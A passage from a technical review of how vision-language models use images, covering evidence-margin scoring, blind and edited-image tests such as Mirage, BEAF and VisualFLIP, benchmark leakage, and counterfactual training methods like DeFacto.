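*MIRL* (2026) scores each token by how much the picture reduces entropy, the spread of the model's predictions. The average of this score over pictures also equals the mutual information when *p̄* is the blind run. Ye and colleagues object that the score can fail badly on a single picture. For example, if a model gives "yellow" a 95% probability without the photograph and "purple" a 95% probability with it, the model is equally certain in both runs. The entropy difference is therefore zero, while the KL divergence is 2.65. This objection seems decisive when the score is used to judge individual answers.

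### The evidence margin

The scores so far make no use of control regions, so they cannot separate the loss of the candles from the mere fact of an edit. *Evidence-RL* builds its three controls into the score. Write *s* for the loss of log-probability when an edit neutralises a region. The evidence margin is

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{ev}} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the control drops, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

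At the party, the evidence drop is 0.288. Suppose that the three control boxes fall on the tablecloth, the balloon and a curtain, and that removing them lowers "six" to 0.72, 0.56 and 0.76. The control drops are 0.105, 0.357 and 0.051, with a mean of 0.171 and a population standard deviation of 0.133. The evidence drop lies 0.876 standard deviations above the mean, and tanh(0.876) is about 0.70. (The sample standard deviation, which divides by two instead of three, would give 0.61.)

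The margin is fairly high even though removing the balloon hurt the answer more than removing the candles did. *Evidence-RL* places its control boxes at random, so one can cover a second piece of evidence. If the second box had covered more curtain instead, at 0.74, the margin would have been 1.00.

That jump comes from the denominator. When the control drops are nearly equal, σ is tiny and almost any difference pushes the margin to its limit. With controls at 0.72, 0.72 and 0.71, for example, an evidence region that lowers "six" to 0.70 gets a margin of 0.998, and one that lowers it to 0.73 gets −0.993. A difference of 0.03 in probability moves the margin from near its maximum to near its minimum. The margin shows whether the evidence region stands out from the controls but not by how much, and three controls give only a rough idea of the normal spread. A larger ε would help. At 0.1, the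 0.998 becomes 0.22 and the party's 0.70 becomes 0.46, though reporting the raw drops next to the margin would help more.

### What a low score can mean

Suppose that removing the candles had left "six" at 0.79. The obvious reading is that the model ignored them, but other explanations fit as well:

- The text may already give the answer, for instance if the question mentions a sixth birthday. Wang and colleagues found such items in mainstream reasoning benchmarks when they screened them by hand.
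- The evidence may appear twice. A model can fall back on the balloon when the candles go and on the candles when the balloon goes, so removing one at a time produces two small drops even if the model depends entirely on the pair.
- The edit may have removed the wrong region.

Blanking the whole picture narrows this down. If "six" falls to 0.20, the model was using something in the picture, and the next step is to remove the candles and balloon together or try other regions. If the model still answers "six" with a blank image, it either answered from the text or ignored the picture. A picture with different evidence can sometimes show which. If the new picture has four candles and a balloon shaped like a 4, a model that still answers "six" has ignored it, unless the question itself says six, in which case a low score isn't a fault.

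*Evidence-RL* tested how much a badly placed region matters by moving and resizing its COCO boxes on 41 counting questions. The average margin was 0.501 for boxes that overlapped the original by at least 70%, 0.219 for boxes with under 30% overlap, and 0.147 for random regions. The original boxes averaged 0.386, less than their slightly displaced copies, so the sample is too small to support fine distinctions. The broad pattern suggests that a slightly misplaced box does little harm, while a badly misplaced one makes a model look much less grounded than it is.

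### What a high score can mean

Some high scores come from flaws left by the edit, and control regions do not always correct for this. *Evidence-RL* matches its control regions by area but not by how hard they are to edit. For example, six candles are harder to paint out cleanly than a patch of plain tablecloth of the same size.

Other high scores reflect sensitivity to any change in the photograph. A model that loses confidence after every change has equally large gains for the candles and the curtain. This effect isn't visible from the gain and the KL divergence alone, but the margin is designed to cancel it out.

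Hong and Quan point out that a refusal also produces a high score, because the probabilities move from an answer to a statement that the picture is blank. In their tests of nine models, refusals accounted for 63% of the cases where a model detected the blank image and its predictions shifted beyond the threshold. Those high scores show only that the models detected the missing picture.

An answer can depend on the picture and still be wrong. Suppose the child is nine, and the balloon is a 9 hanging upside down. A model that reads it as a 6 and answers "six" relies entirely on the picture. Its gain for "six" is large, its margin may be close to 1, and only the gain for the reference answer "nine" would show the mistake.

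Answers that depend more on the picture tend to be correct more often. Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe 5,000 photographs and compared the words for objects that were present with the words for objects it made up. The words for made-up objects had a lower average KL divergence, as expected if they came from the language prior. But this is a difference between averages, and a balloon the model misread in the picture would still have a high score.

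## What paired tests show about current models

The simplest paired test removes the image entirely, and many models then describe an image that does not exist. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about scans, photographs, documents and diagrams and sent them without images to GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts often do.

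GPT-5 classified a reply as invented unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt. Confident answers from general knowledge therefore counted as invented, so the rates may be somewhat high. The tests also used the companies' APIs, and the same models noticed the missing image more often in the chat apps.

### Benchmark scores without the picture

These blind answers are often correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks without the images and found that the models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

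This ratio exaggerates how much the text supplies, because it includes lucky guesses. On the image questions of MedXpertQA, a five-option medical exam, GPT-5.1 was right 43.9% of the time without the images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Random picking would score 20%, so the model was 23.9 points above chance without the images and 45.5 points above it with them. About half of its advantage over guessing therefore depended on the images. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope pictures, Gemini-3-Pro got 32.1% right without the images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. These figures come from counts that Asadi and colleagues give for a later step, and they contradict the paper's statement that the score without images always exceeded the amount that the images added.

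Blind scores depend heavily on the questions. They stayed in single digits on the set that Singla and colleagues wrote to require the image. Older public benchmarks are easier to answer blind, partly because models may have trained on them. Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy rose on both benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tested by naming the benchmark in the prompt.

To find out how far text alone could go, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on the text of 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many answers. It is weak evidence about whether the other models used the X-rays, and they may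 well have done so. The model also had an advantage over the radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way.

Benchmark builders often screen for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This misses some of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when told that the image was missing than when not told. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it scored higher when not told in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes and picks up hidden patterns only when it behaves as if it had an image. The evidence for separate modes is indirect. The model was also told to write down its reason when it was asked to guess, which could have changed its answers.

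Their own filter, B-Clean, therefore leaves the prompt as it is. It runs every candidate model without images and deletes each question that at least one gets right. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro as candidates, 240 of 1,042 questions survived in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. Lucky guesses also remove questions, so the share removed, about three quarters, overstates the share answerable from text. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would delete about half of a benchmark in which every question needed the image.

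The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. With the images supplied, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the filtered one, which is below chance. Accuracy can fall this low because the filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so the text pushes a model that still relies partly on it towards a wrong option every time. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell much less, from 76.0% to 67.1% for GPT-5.1, and Gemini-2.5-Pro stayed at 68%. Asadi and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks. The gaps between them after filtering are about five questions out of 428 and ten out of 514, so I would call both a tie.

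### Medical images

Medical benchmarks had the highest blind scores in these tests, and two studies have looked at them more closely. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* tests a model on each question under six conditions: the real image, a plain grey image, the real image cut up and shuffled, no image, a similar-looking image with a different correct answer, and a corrupted copy with noise, blur, compression damage or covered patches. The table gives the accuracy of three related models on 400 questions from four benchmarks. Two of the models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers trained further with reinforcement learning on medical questions.

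| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Trained further on text-only questions | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Trained further on questions with images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |

The study takes the bottom row as a sign that training with images taught the model to rely on text, since the model scores 54.8% with no image and only 58.8% with the real one. The grey-image column does not fit that reading, because there the model loses 12.5 points, almost the same as the original model's 13.0. A likely explanation is that the original model often declines to answer without an image, which counts as wrong, and that reinforcement learning trained this habit away. In that case the no-image column measures willingness to guess as well as reliance on text.

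The study also reports the share of questions that each model got wrong without the image but right with it, which was 22.0% for the original model. For every model, this share equals accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. That would mean no model ever got a question right without the image and wrong with it. This is hard to believe, because the original model got 14% of questions right with a shuffled image and wrong with the real one, so the reported shares are probably net differences in accuracy.

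The most striking contrast came from replacing each image with a similar one that has a different answer, which lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of the gap exists because a model that scores 56.5% with the real image and 43.5% with a grey one has little accuracy to lose. The medical pairs may also be very hard to tell apart. CLIP, the model that picked the matches, gave the medical pairs that the study collected for training an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model ignores the scan or processes it and misses the small difference.

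*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) tested models on 2,548 yes/no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection, then replaced each X-ray with one that had the opposite label, which reversed the right answer. One model answered "yes" whatever the image. Another changed its answers, but the changes did not follow the labels, so it would have scored as sensitive to the image on a test that only counted changed answers. Four systems did use the X-rays, but after the swap they gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had first got right. Those answers were now wrong, so on these questions the systems were no more accurate than chance on the second X-ray.

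### Hiding the part that matters

Removing only part of an image should show which part an answer depends on, but the results are harder to interpret because the rest of the scene often still contains clues to the answer.

Lan and colleagues used POPE's yes/no questions about objects in photographs. When they randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens after the vision encoder had processed the image, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped by only about three points. Since the encoder mixes information between patches, the remaining tokens probably still described most of the scene. Blacking out 75% of the image before the encoder processed it lowered the accuracy of seven open models from 94–98% to 76–81%, still well above the 50–57% they scored with no image.

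They then took photographs for which "yes" was the right answer and altered only the object the question was about. The table shows how often each model still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Surrounding box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
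| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that the models' use of images is shallow, because they can answer from the surrounding scene instead of the object. The last column partly supports this. When an unrelated object replaces the baseball glove, the right answer is "no", but the models still said "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases. Some of those answers could be right if the photograph contained a second glove. The two middle columns are weaker evidence, because a covered object may still be there. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" 84% of the time with the black box and 34% with the replacement, so many of its "yes" answers with the box were guesses that changed when the picture showed something else.

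Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred whole images from twelve benchmarks at seven increasing strengths, the last of which leaves no recognisable outlines, and counted the answers that stayed the same at every strength. Averaged over the benchmarks, 32% of answers did not change for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% for its 7-billion-parameter version and 48% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers did not change. Those answers were 93.3% correct, while accuracy over the whole benchmark fell from 92.7% to 56.8%.

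The RePOPE numbers seem to show that the benchmark rewards models for ignoring the picture, but they would also fit a model that answers "no" whenever it can't make anything out. About half of the questions ask about absent objects, and such a model's answers to those would stay the same and stay correct. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model guessing by coin toss would keep one answer through all seven steps less than 1% of the time. That calculation rules out random guessing, but not a fixed default answer.

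### When the probabilities barely move

A model can keep the same answer after an image is edited but become much less confident in it, so Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tracked the probabilities instead. Software finds the object that the question names and blurs only that region. The Visual Sensitivity Index is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the blur. Zhang tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on POPE and two other visual perception benchmarks. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 40 to 97% of questions had an index below 0.05, which Zhang treats as insensitive.

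In a yes/no question, an index of 0.05 corresponds to the probability of "yes" falling from 0.90 to 0.78. Answer probabilities therefore shifted noticeably on some questions just under the cutoff. But about a quarter of the questions in one sample of 200 had an index below 0.01, meaning the probabilities barely changed. Blurring the whole image had a much larger effect on the same sample. With Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of questions fell below 0.05 when only the region was blurred, compared with 6% when the whole image was, so the model clearly reacts to the image as a whole.

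The same questions tend to be insensitive across models. Zhang ranked the questions by sensitivity for each model and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.40 over the fifteen pairs of models. It was higher for pairs from the same family (0.51) than for pairs from different families (0.37). Zhang attributes insensitivity to the question and perhaps to how developers pretrain vision encoders.

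I find the first half of that conclusion more convincing. All six models received the same blurred pictures. If the software blurred the wrong region, or if the question can be answered from the rest of the scene, every model will look insensitive on that item, even if it uses the image. The share of insensitive questions was typically highest on HallusionBench, where many images are charts and diagrams, and Zhang acknowledges that blurring a region works poorly there. A figure such as 97% therefore depends on the benchmark and the blurring method as well as the model, and one insensitive item is weak evidence that a model ignores the image.

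Low sensitivity is also an unreliable sign of a wrong answer. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual details, it got 15% of the least sensitive questions wrong and 25% of the most sensitive. The index separated wrong answers from right ones best for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on mathematics and science questions, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87, but those figures are based on only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same mathematics category, the AUC was 0.29, worse than chance. In ten of the eighteen combinations of model and perception benchmark, the model's own confidence was the best guide to errors.

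### Where the evidence gets lost inside the model

If a model's answer stays the same when the picture changes, its vision encoder may not have encoded the change, or its language model may not have used it. Zhang tested this on 83 questions where the blur had barely affected Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a simple classifier to tell blurred pictures from originals using only the vision encoder's output. The classifiers were right 72 to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the models' most probable next token changed on only 2 to 11% of the same questions. Zhang infers that the encoder's output contains information about the blur, but the language model does not pass it on to its answer.

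The comparison is loose because detecting that part of a picture is blurry is a different task from deciding whether the picture contains a spoon. A model that can still make out the spoon should give the same answer. Zhang also subtracts one percentage from the other and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71, but a classifier guessing at random, with 50% accuracy, would still have produced a gap of about 0.4.

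Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence in the second part of their work, where they looked for the correct answer inside the model. They used 197 pairs of pictures of familiar things. Each pair had a normal picture and one with an edited count, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer to both pictures.

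Researchers trained a small network, called a probe, at every layer of the language model to read the count from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. They then applied the probes to the edited pictures for which the model had answered with the usual number. In 49.8% of those cases, an accurate probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half, but later layers moved back towards the usual number. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. So in roughly half or more of these failures, the language model had information about the extra leg but still answered with the usual number.

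A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhou and colleagues also ran an intervention. They processed the normal picture, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the edited picture, and let the model finish. Replacing an early or middle state hardly affected the output. At layer 27 of 36, the change in the log-odds of the true count relative to the usual one jumped from 0.067 to 0.223, and it reached 0.301 at the final layer. Replacing the final state gives the same output as showing the edited picture, so the extra leg multiplied the odds of the true count, relative to the usual one, by only about 1.35 (e^0.301).

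Most of the jump at layer 27 came from the attention step, which suggests that the last token collects evidence from the other tokens late and weakly. The intervention covered only the 3-billion-parameter model, though the weaker, correlational version of the finding also held in two 7-billion-parameter models. Much larger models may behave differently.

### Removing an object so that "yes" becomes "no"

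A model's failure is harder to explain away when an edit reverses the correct answer than when it only blurs the image. *BEAF* (Moon et al., 2024), a benchmark of photographs with objects painted out, was an early test of this kind for modern vision-language models. The model must answer questions such as "Is there an apple?" before and after the apple is removed. *BEAF* sorts the results into outcomes whose percentages add up to 100%. True Understanding means both answers are right, Ignorance means both are wrong, and Stubbornness means the model gives the same answer twice, with repeated "yes" and repeated "no" reported separately. Indecision, a separate control score, measures how often a model goes from right to wrong, or the reverse, on questions about objects that the edit did not touch.

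The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had a True Understanding of 24.3%. For 72.0% of removed objects, it said "yes" both before and after the removal. Its ordinary accuracy over all the questions was 74.9%, because most of them concerned other objects, and the right answer to more than two thirds of all questions was "no". Shikra had the highest True Understanding of the six models, at 52.7%. Its training with object locations may have helped, but it was also more inclined to say "no" in general. For 15.7% of removed objects, it said "no" both times, which means it had missed the object while it was still there.

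Indecision was between 5 and 7% for all six. LLaVA's "yes" answers about the removed objects fell from 96.4% to 72.2%, so the edits changed its answers by more than its normal instability would explain. All these models date from 2023, and their successors do better. The two generations can be roughly compared through the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which answered "yes" for 61% of the removed objects in *BEAF* and 63% of the replaced objects in the later test by Lan and colleagues. Three Qwen3-VL models answered "yes" for 27 to 35% of the replaced objects in that test.

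### Changing the evidence so that the answer flips

Yes/no questions about objects are now easy for the strongest models. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test made of 687 image pairs. The question is the same for both images in a pair, but a small edit changes the right answer. An edit may add an object to be counted, alter a printed value or a colour, move something, or change a rule, for instance by turning a mirror in a diagram so that a laser beam ends somewhere new. Programs drew 515 of the pairs from templates. For the other 172, an image editor altered images from MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems with figures.

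The model receives each image in a separate call. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right. Among pairs with at least one right answer, the collapse rate is the share in which the model gave the same answer for both images. For example, if a model gets both answers right in four of ten pairs, one right in another four and none right in the last two, its pair accuracy is 40%. If it repeated its answer in three of the pairs with one right, its collapse rate is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%.

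Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models in May 2026. The first two columns of the table give their results for seven of those models. The other two columns are calculated from their single-image accuracy figures.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Pairs with exactly one right answer | Share of those with the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% | 39% | 65% |
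| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% | 47% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% | 12% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% | 13% | 54% |

Pair accuracy has risen fast, from 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from early 2025 that many training studies start from, to about 80% for the best models of spring 2026. The collapse rate also fell steeply, but much of that fall follows from the higher accuracy. Fully solved pairs count in the denominator but cannot collapse, because their two right answers differ. The last column removes this effect. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash solved only one side of a pair, it gave the same answer to the other image about half the time. That isn't far below the 65% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though it happened in far fewer pairs. Some of these repeats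 are accidental, since a model that misread the second image and picked at random among four wrong options would repeat its earlier answer a quarter of the time.

The collapse rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models, 2.9%, yet it failed at least one side of 58% of the pairs. It repeated answers less often than random errors would produce, possibly because of the scoring method. A reply that reaches the 4,096-token limit without a final answer counts as wrong and cannot match another answer, and Zhu and colleagues warn that such replies lower the collapse rate. Kimi's results are consistent with long reasoning that ran out of tokens, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happened to each model.

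For five models, the tests also included control edits, which changed a region of similar size that had no bearing on the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer in 96% of cases after a decisive edit and in 2% after an irrelevant one. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%. An unstable model like GPT-5-mini will have a lower collapse rate because its answers often change even when the relevant evidence doesn't, so the rate overstates how well it uses that evidence.

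A model may also repeat its answer because it fails to see the difference between the two images. As Zhu and colleagues changed more of the decisive elements in some of their counting and spatial templates, models collapsed less often. Collapse was also more common on tasks that require following a path through a diagram than on arithmetic. Both results fit a model that uses the image but misses small differences. Five models that can crop or zoom into the image, all trained further from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had pair accuracies of 7.1 to 10.6%, against 9.2% for the original, and collapse rates of 42.6 to 53.0%, against 53.0%. Cropping and zooming may have made repeated answers somewhat rarer, but they hardly helped the models answer both images correctly.

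The absolute scores call for some caution. The test set leaves out pairs that showed "ceiling behavior", presumably those that models solved too easily, so the remaining pairs are harder than a random sample of such edits. The prompt did not allow models to write out their reasoning, which puts those without a hidden reasoning phase at a disadvantage. Most of the images are diagrams drawn by a program, and a model that handles them well may still misread an X-ray.

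### When both images arrive in one conversation

In a second version of the test, the model answers the question about the original image, then receives the edited image and the same question in the same conversation. Pair accuracy fell for nine of the ten models in the main comparison. Qwen3.6-Plus dropped from 80.2% to 49.3%, GLM-5V-Turbo from 59.7% to 21.3%, and Grok 4.3 from 52.5% to 27.2%. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash (12 points), Claude Opus 4.7 (5 points) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1% to 76.6%). GPT-4o improved from 23.3% to 31.0%.

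Both versions of the test use the same second image, which these models can often read correctly but do not here. The difference is that the text before the image now contains the model's own earlier answer. Qwen3.6-Plus repeated that answer in 39.2% of the cases that Zhu and colleagues counted. The earlier answer seems to act much like a language prior that comes from the conversation instead of the training data. The model may also mistake the second image for a repeat of the first, since the edits are small and the question gives no sign of a change. Telling the model that the image is new would help distinguish these explanations.

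## Training a model to change or withhold its answer when the evidence is gone

The most direct way to train on a pair is to give each picture its own target answer. A picture of a purple banana gets the target "purple". When a patch hides the banana, early methods only removed "yellow" as a target, while later ones train the model to write "unknown" or explain why it cannot answer.

### Taking the old answer away

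Chen and colleagues designed *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing* for the VQA systems of 2020, which did not write text. An object detector turned the photograph into a list of objects, each with its own features, and a network gave every answer on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1. For the question about the colour of a man's tie, the method works like this:

1. Software takes the nouns from the question and the answer and keeps the detected objects whose names are closest to them in meaning.
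2. Each of these objects gets a contribution score: the gradient of the probability of "green" with respect to the object's features, summed over the features. A high score means that strengthening those features would make "green" more likely.
3. The method converts the scores into shares that sum to one and keeps the top objects until their shares exceed 0.65. These objects form one image. Everything else in the photograph forms the other, which is the altered image.
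4. The model answers the question from the kept objects alone. The method deletes the model's top few answers from the list of correct answers, and whatever remains becomes the label for the altered image. If "green" was the only correct answer and the model found it, every answer now has a target of zero.
5. The model trains on the original and on the altered image.

Step 4 assumes that if the kept objects are enough to produce "green", they hold the evidence and the rest of the picture does not. This assumption fails when the model gets "green" from the question, because it will then say "green" whatever objects it receives. The method will delete "green" from the label even if the tie is still in the altered image, and the training will just make the model less likely to give the answer that the question suggests.

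Chen and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test. They added it to LMH, which already counteracts the prior by training alongside a question-only network. Accuracy rose from 52.45% to 58.23% with altered images, and to 58.95% when about half of the altered examples had a masked word in the question instead of a masked object. On a plain model without LMH, altered images added only 1.3 points (39.68% to 40.98%).

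Much of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 69.81% to 80.53% with altered images. Accuracy on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number rose from 45.54% to 48.13%. A method that only suppresses the expected answer would also do well on yes/no questions in VQA-CP, because the expected answer is often wrong there. Chen and colleagues also used the word-similarity score from step 1 to check whether the objects that most influenced the answers were related to the question. The average score for the single most influential object was 29.67 for LMH, 30.24 after training with altered images, and 33.43 after training with altered questions as well. The altered images therefore did little to move the model towards relevant objects.

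On VQA v2, where the prior still helps, the full method lowered LMH from 61.64% to 59.91%. The plain model scored 63.48%.

A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), fixed two weaknesses. Detectors often draw several boxes around one object, so the tie could remain visible in a duplicate box. The new version also removes any box that overlaps a critical one by at least 60%. This catches near-copies, but a box around the whole man overlaps the small tie box by far less, so its features stay in the altered image. The second fix replaces the deletion in step 4 with a graded target. If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.8 from the kept objects, the target for "green" in the altered image is 0.2. The follow-up also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's predictions towards those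 for another example with the same question type and answer, and pushes them away from those for a masked version of that example.

### Using the difference between the two pictures

Mixing altered images into the training data discards the information about which picture belongs to which. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used it. Let *x* be the features of a picture with a dog, *x′* the features after someone has removed the dog, and *f* the model's score for "dog". The difference *x* − *x′* is the direction in which "dog" should become more likely, and the gradient of *f* is the direction in which it actually does. An extra loss penalises the angle between them:

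$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GS}} = 1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f(x),\; x - x'\right)$$

Teney and colleagues write the difference in the opposite order, which suits a pair whose label changes from "no" to "yes". The loss requires two extra backward passes per batch.

Teney and colleagues tested their method on listing the objects in COCO photographs, with inpainted copies as the altered images. On inpainted test photographs, mean average precision, a score that rises when the model ranks present objects above absent ones, was 58.1 without altered training images and 64.0 with them. Adding the gradient loss raised it to 65.2. With randomly paired images, the score was 63.9, so the small extra gain came from the true pairs. Scores on ordinary photographs did not fall (71.8 without altered images, 72.9 with the full method).

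The results on VQA-CP v2 were mixed. Teney and colleagues masked the objects that people had looked at when answering and set the target score of every answer to zero. They knew which objects these were for about 7% of the training questions. In a system already built to resist the prior, the gradient loss raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. In a simpler system, trained only on questions that are neither yes/no nor counting, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.0% with the altered images, then fell to 44.7% with the gradient loss. They warn that many methods for VQA-CP choose their final model by its test score, and that a model answering yes/no questions at random can exceed 62% on them.

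### Teaching the model to say "unknown"

A model that writes text has to write something, so a target of zero for every answer is not available. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, use the word "unknown". They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 images, in three cases:

- The evidence is visible, and the model should give the answer.
- A mask covers the evidence, and the model should say "unknown".
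- A mask covers irrelevant regions, and the model should give the answer.

Without the third case, every masked picture in training would have the target "unknown", and a model could score perfectly by looking for masks. Masking irrelevant regions breaks that link, though perhaps not completely. The formula in *DeFacto* removes all irrelevant regions, which in most photographs cover far more of the picture than the evidence does. If the masks follow the formula, a model could still infer the right response from their size.

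To find the evidence, Qwen2.5-VL first reads the question and lists what is relevant to it, such as "man's shirt". A region proposer and a text reader then suggest candidate boxes, and the DINO-X detector scores each box against the list. Boxes that score above a threshold count as evidence, and the rest count as irrelevant.

Training uses GRPO, and the model has to write down the boxes it relied on, its reasoning and its answer. One part of the reward is for the correct format and another for boxes that overlap the evidence. The main part depends on the answer:

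| | Reward |
|---|---|
| Evidence visible | 1 if the answer is right, minus γ_unk if it is "unknown" |
| Evidence masked | ρ_unk for "unknown", minus γ_guess for any other answer, minus a further γ_corr if that answer is the original one |

With the banana masked, answering "purple" lowers the reward by γ_guess, while answering "yellow" lowers it by γ_guess + γ_corr, because a correct answer without evidence is the strongest indication of a guess. If the detector missed part of the evidence, a model that reads the answer from a second, unmasked sign in the photograph wrongly gets the lowest possible reward.

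The trained model beat the original on all fifteen benchmarks that Xu and colleagues report, by 0.6 to 17.7 points. The next table compares the original model with the versions they trained to isolate the effect of each ingredient.

| Training | VQA v2 | OK-VQA | ScienceQA | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.0 | 58.9 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 79.1 |
| Supervised, original images only | 61.2 | 42.0 | 82.7 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
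| Supervised, all three cases | 66.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 |
| GRPO without the reward for masked evidence | 70.4 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 58.4 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| Full method | 72.1 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 82.9 |

Xu and colleagues credit the masked images with a gain of 32.4 points on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents. But supervised training on the original images had first cut the model's score there from 92.0 to 51.9, so most of that gain recovers lost performance. Comparing the fourth and fifth rows is cleaner, but the fifth adds two rewards at once, one for saying "unknown" and one for choosing the right boxes. No version leaves out the masks over irrelevant regions, so the effect of the third case cannot be determined from the table.

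### Why ordinary training does not teach a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. Take the best possible model, and the best possible model that ignores the picture. Their average losses differ by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid I, x)$$

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The right-hand side is the mutual information between picture and answer for a given question, this time in the training data instead of in the model's predictions. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow and 5% are green, and that the photograph always settles which. A model that ignores the photograph and says "yellow" with a probability of 0.95 then has an average loss of 0.20, and a perfect model has a loss of 0.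 For a question with two equally likely answers, the gap would be 0.69. The better the question predicts the answer, the less the loss rewards looking.

This explains a weak incentive but doesn't show that training produces a model that ignores pictures. The gap also isn't always small. In the ten fields Ahmed and colleagues studied, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points.

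Ahmed and colleagues' second argument, which bears more directly on refusals, is that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to them. They suppose that the model fills in the most likely image for the question and answers about that. This is unproven, but their experiments support the point about missing supervision. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with the right image. Given blank or wrong images afterward, it answered as if the image supported the question in 96% of cases, up from 45% before fine-tuning.

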